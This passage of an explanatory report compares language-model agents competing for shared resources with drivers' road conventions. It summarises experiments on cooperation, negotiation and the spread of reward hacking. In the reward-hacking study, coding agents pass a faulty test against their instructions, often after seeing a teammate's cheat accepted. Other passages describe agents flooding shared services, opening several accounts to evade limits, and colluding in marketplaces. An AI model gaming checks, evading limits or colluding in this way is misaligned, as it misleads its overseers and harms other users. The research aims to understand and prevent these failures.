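Fairness on both sides also wasted road space. With traffic facts, about a quarter of agreements between two fair agents left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed, much as two cars that both wait leave a gap unused.

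Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents' behaviour also depends on how far ahead the prompt tells them to look. Their agents, based on Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent received a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids, and paid what it bid. When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. Two agents that each valued the full capacity at 2 each bid 0.5 and made a profit of 0.5. If both had bid 0.1, each would still have received half the capacity and would have made 0.9. But either could then have made about 1.2 by raising its bid to 0.35.

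With a different prompt, pairs of agents moved towards low bids in three runs of ten rounds each. However, that prompt included an explanation that both agents would benefit from bidding less, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. The runs show that language-model agents can carry out a cooperative plan written for them, but are weak evidence that agents would think of one themselves.

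Yao and colleagues also used the Cournot game, a standard model of competing producers in which profit per unit falls as total output rises. In one run, two agents started at the equilibrium output of 5 each. One cut its output first, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75, the level that maximised their joint profit. The researchers then scripted one agent's moves, making it jump to 5.625. The other retaliated without escalating, raising its output to 5, and quickly returned to 3.75 after the scripted agent had cut its output to 2.5. Because only one agent was free to respond, the test doesn't show whether two agents that both retaliate would de-escalate.

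Cooperation weakened as a known final round approached. It also failed in larger groups where agents could see total output but not each other's actions, and between agents that valued the resource very differently.

### Negotiating with a shared goal

Language models have also negotiated for individual cars. In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated cars that each used a small language model to resolve conflicts through discussion in ordinary language with the models in nearby cars. After each round, an automatic evaluator scored the plan for agreement, safety and efficiency, and generated feedback for the cars on what to improve.

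Liu and colleagues tested the system on 92 tasks with two to eight cars, at intersections, merges and lane changes. It achieved a perfect score on 80 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent for a system that followed fixed rules based on traffic norms. The two systems did equally well at intersections, and most of the advantage came from lane changes, where negotiation raised the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent.

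These results concern failed coordination. LMDrive, a language-model system in which cars don't negotiate, sometimes left two cars stopped close together, each yielding to the other. Cars can resolve this by talking to each other, but unrestricted talking made matters worse. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that grouped cars likely to conflict, the cars kept stopping and got no perfect scores.

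The experiment is weak evidence about rivals because Liu and colleagues designed the system to maximise the combined performance of all the cars. No car had a reason to exaggerate its urgency or break a promise. Rival companies would also have to agree on who runs the evaluator. In CoLMDriver, any car in the group could run it, but a car serving its owner's interests might score the plans in its own favour.

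### Bad conduct can spread by example

Agents may also start to behave worse without provocation, by copying what has worked for another agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents were teammates writing code, so the results concern imitation rather than rivalry. Each task had one faulty automatic test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

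When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. As in escalation, cheating increased over time in response to others, but the agents were following an example, not defending themselves.

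Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, which was labelled as having failed review in nearly every case. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. But most agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

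Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating was also limited among other models, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

The same thing could happen to a convention among rivals. An agent that sees another jump a queue and keep its place learns that jumping the queue works and that nobody stops it. Rivals may be quicker than teammates to copy this, because they lose out if they don't. But they may also be less inclined to treat a competitor's behaviour as a guide to what is allowed. Vaid's experiments don't show which is more likely, but they show that testing an agent alone may not reveal how it will behave around other agents.

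### How digital spaces differ from roads

Most language-model agents will compete for things other than road space, such as appointments, goods or time on a shared computer. Digital spaces vary widely, but they differ from roads in some general ways that affect which outcomes are likely.

| | Roads | Booking systems | Marketplaces | Shared computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a clash | Delay, damage or injury | A failed request, often free to repeat | A lost deal or a worse price | Slow service for everyone, or an outage |
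| Speed | Seconds | Fractions of a second | Fractions of a second to days | Fractions of a second |
| Changing identity | Difficult, because cars have number plates | Easy unless the system checks identity | Easy, but a new trader has no ratings | Easy unless accounts cost money |
| Who can see conduct | Anyone nearby | Mainly the operator | The operator, and other traders in part | Mainly the operator |
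| Who sets the rules | The government | The operator | The operator and the law | The operator, or nobody on the open internet |

The most important difference is probably that a clash does the agents little harm. If a booking request fails, an agent can send another almost at once. This corresponds to a small P in the narrow-street example, which favours stable aggression.

For example, suppose ten agents each send 10 requests per second to a service that can answer 100. If it receives more than that, it answers a random 100 of them. At first, every request gets an answer. If one agent doubles its requests to 20, it gets about 18 answers per second and the others get about 9 each. If all ten then send 20, each is back to 10 answers and half of all requests fail. An agent that went back to sending 10 on its own would get only about 5 answers, so it has no reason to cut back if its owner wants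 as many answers as possible.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which assistants with different users share a service that slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. It proposes simulating users who copy whichever combination of model and attitude, collective or selfish, earns the most. Insistence could spread among cars in the same way. The paper also mentions a real case in which programs collecting AI training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Much of the harm fell on others, as it does with pushy driving.

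Digital agents make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users can control only the general policy. Rival robotaxi companies might take months to escalate through software updates, but agents that can adjust their own behaviour could go through as many rounds in minutes, before their owners noticed. The same speed would let an operator test a new rule in thousands of simulated encounters before introducing it.

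Retaliation does little to deter an agent that can easily change its identity. An online agent with a bad record may be able to open a new account, and its owner could open several at once to get around a limit of 10 requests per account. Ticket sellers have faced this problem for years, and a 2016 US law forbids buyers from using software to get around sellers' purchase limits. Requiring a deposit or an identity check makes new accounts harder to open, but this also affects honest newcomers.

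Agents also have more difficulty seeing one another's conduct than cars do. When two cars meet on a narrow street, both can detect which one yielded, but a user of a shared server may notice only that the service is slow. The agents that Yao and colleagues tested stopped cooperating under conditions much like this. An operator could help by showing each agent what the others have used, but in a marketplace the same information could help sellers collude.

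Digital spaces have an advantage over roads in that an operator can often enforce a rule immediately. A booking system can refuse an agent that tries to take a second appointment, whereas police usually have to catch a car after it has broken the rule. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggested that a platform could introduce limits or priority queues if the agents of well-resourced users kept taking all the scarce slots. They did not test these measures, and they warned that taking turns might work for a few agents but fail among many, as agents learned to flood the channel.

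An operator may also have its own interests. A marketplace that sells its own goods could give its own agents priority, and other agents might still do better by obeying its rules than by leaving. The open internet may have no operator. Lee and colleagues pointed out that agents there may have no shared protocol and no way to settle disputes.

A lack of conflict between agents in a marketplace can be a sign of collusion. If sellers' agents stopped undercutting each other, for example, buyers would pay more. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) considered agents that negotiate for creators and for people who want to use the creators' work. They expected miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and proposed a combination of legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight. They made a legal argument and ran no experiment, but their concern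 about collusion is reasonable.

### Which road conventions have been tried on language models?

Researchers have tested digital counterparts of some of the methods that keep cars cooperative:

| On the road | Counterpart for language-model agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy term | An instruction to be fair | Agreement rose from 32 to 99 per cent when both agents had it (Zhou and colleagues) |
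| Sharing intentions by radio | A public message log | Conflict fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent, mostly before agents could read any messages (Chupilkin) |
| Punishing a bully | Raising output after the other side does | Cooperation returned in one scripted test (Yao and colleagues) |
| Negotiating a manoeuvre | Discussion in ordinary language | Success was 80 per cent, against 72 for fixed rules, among cars with a shared goal (Liu and colleagues) |
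| Enforcing rules | A reviewer that rejects cheating | About a third of agents still cheated, among teammates (Vaid) |

Fairness instructions have the strongest evidence among agents with opposing interests, but an owner can remove them, just as an owner can remove the courtesy term.

The largest gap in these experiments is the lack of right-of-way rules. None gave rival language-model agents a queue, a reservation system or karma credits, and none let an owner replace a badly behaved agent with one that had a new identity. Mori and Johnson calculated how well random requests would work as a baseline, but did not have the language models make requests at random.

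Simpler machines have used random tie-breaking for decades, and it settles who goes first even between identical machines. On early Ethernet networks, which linked computers by a shared cable, two computers that transmitted at the same moment each waited for a random time before trying again. Each picked one of two waiting times after the first clash and one of four after the second, and the number kept doubling for the next several clashes. The chance of another clash between the two computers so fell from a half to a quarter, then to an eighth.

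But it relies on every computer following the same rule. A computer that always picked the shortest wait would usually get ahead of the others. Manufacturers built the rule into their network hardware, so few owners could change it. The owner of a language-model agent could change the agent's rule by adding a sentence to its prompt, unless the operator of the shared space picked the waiting times.
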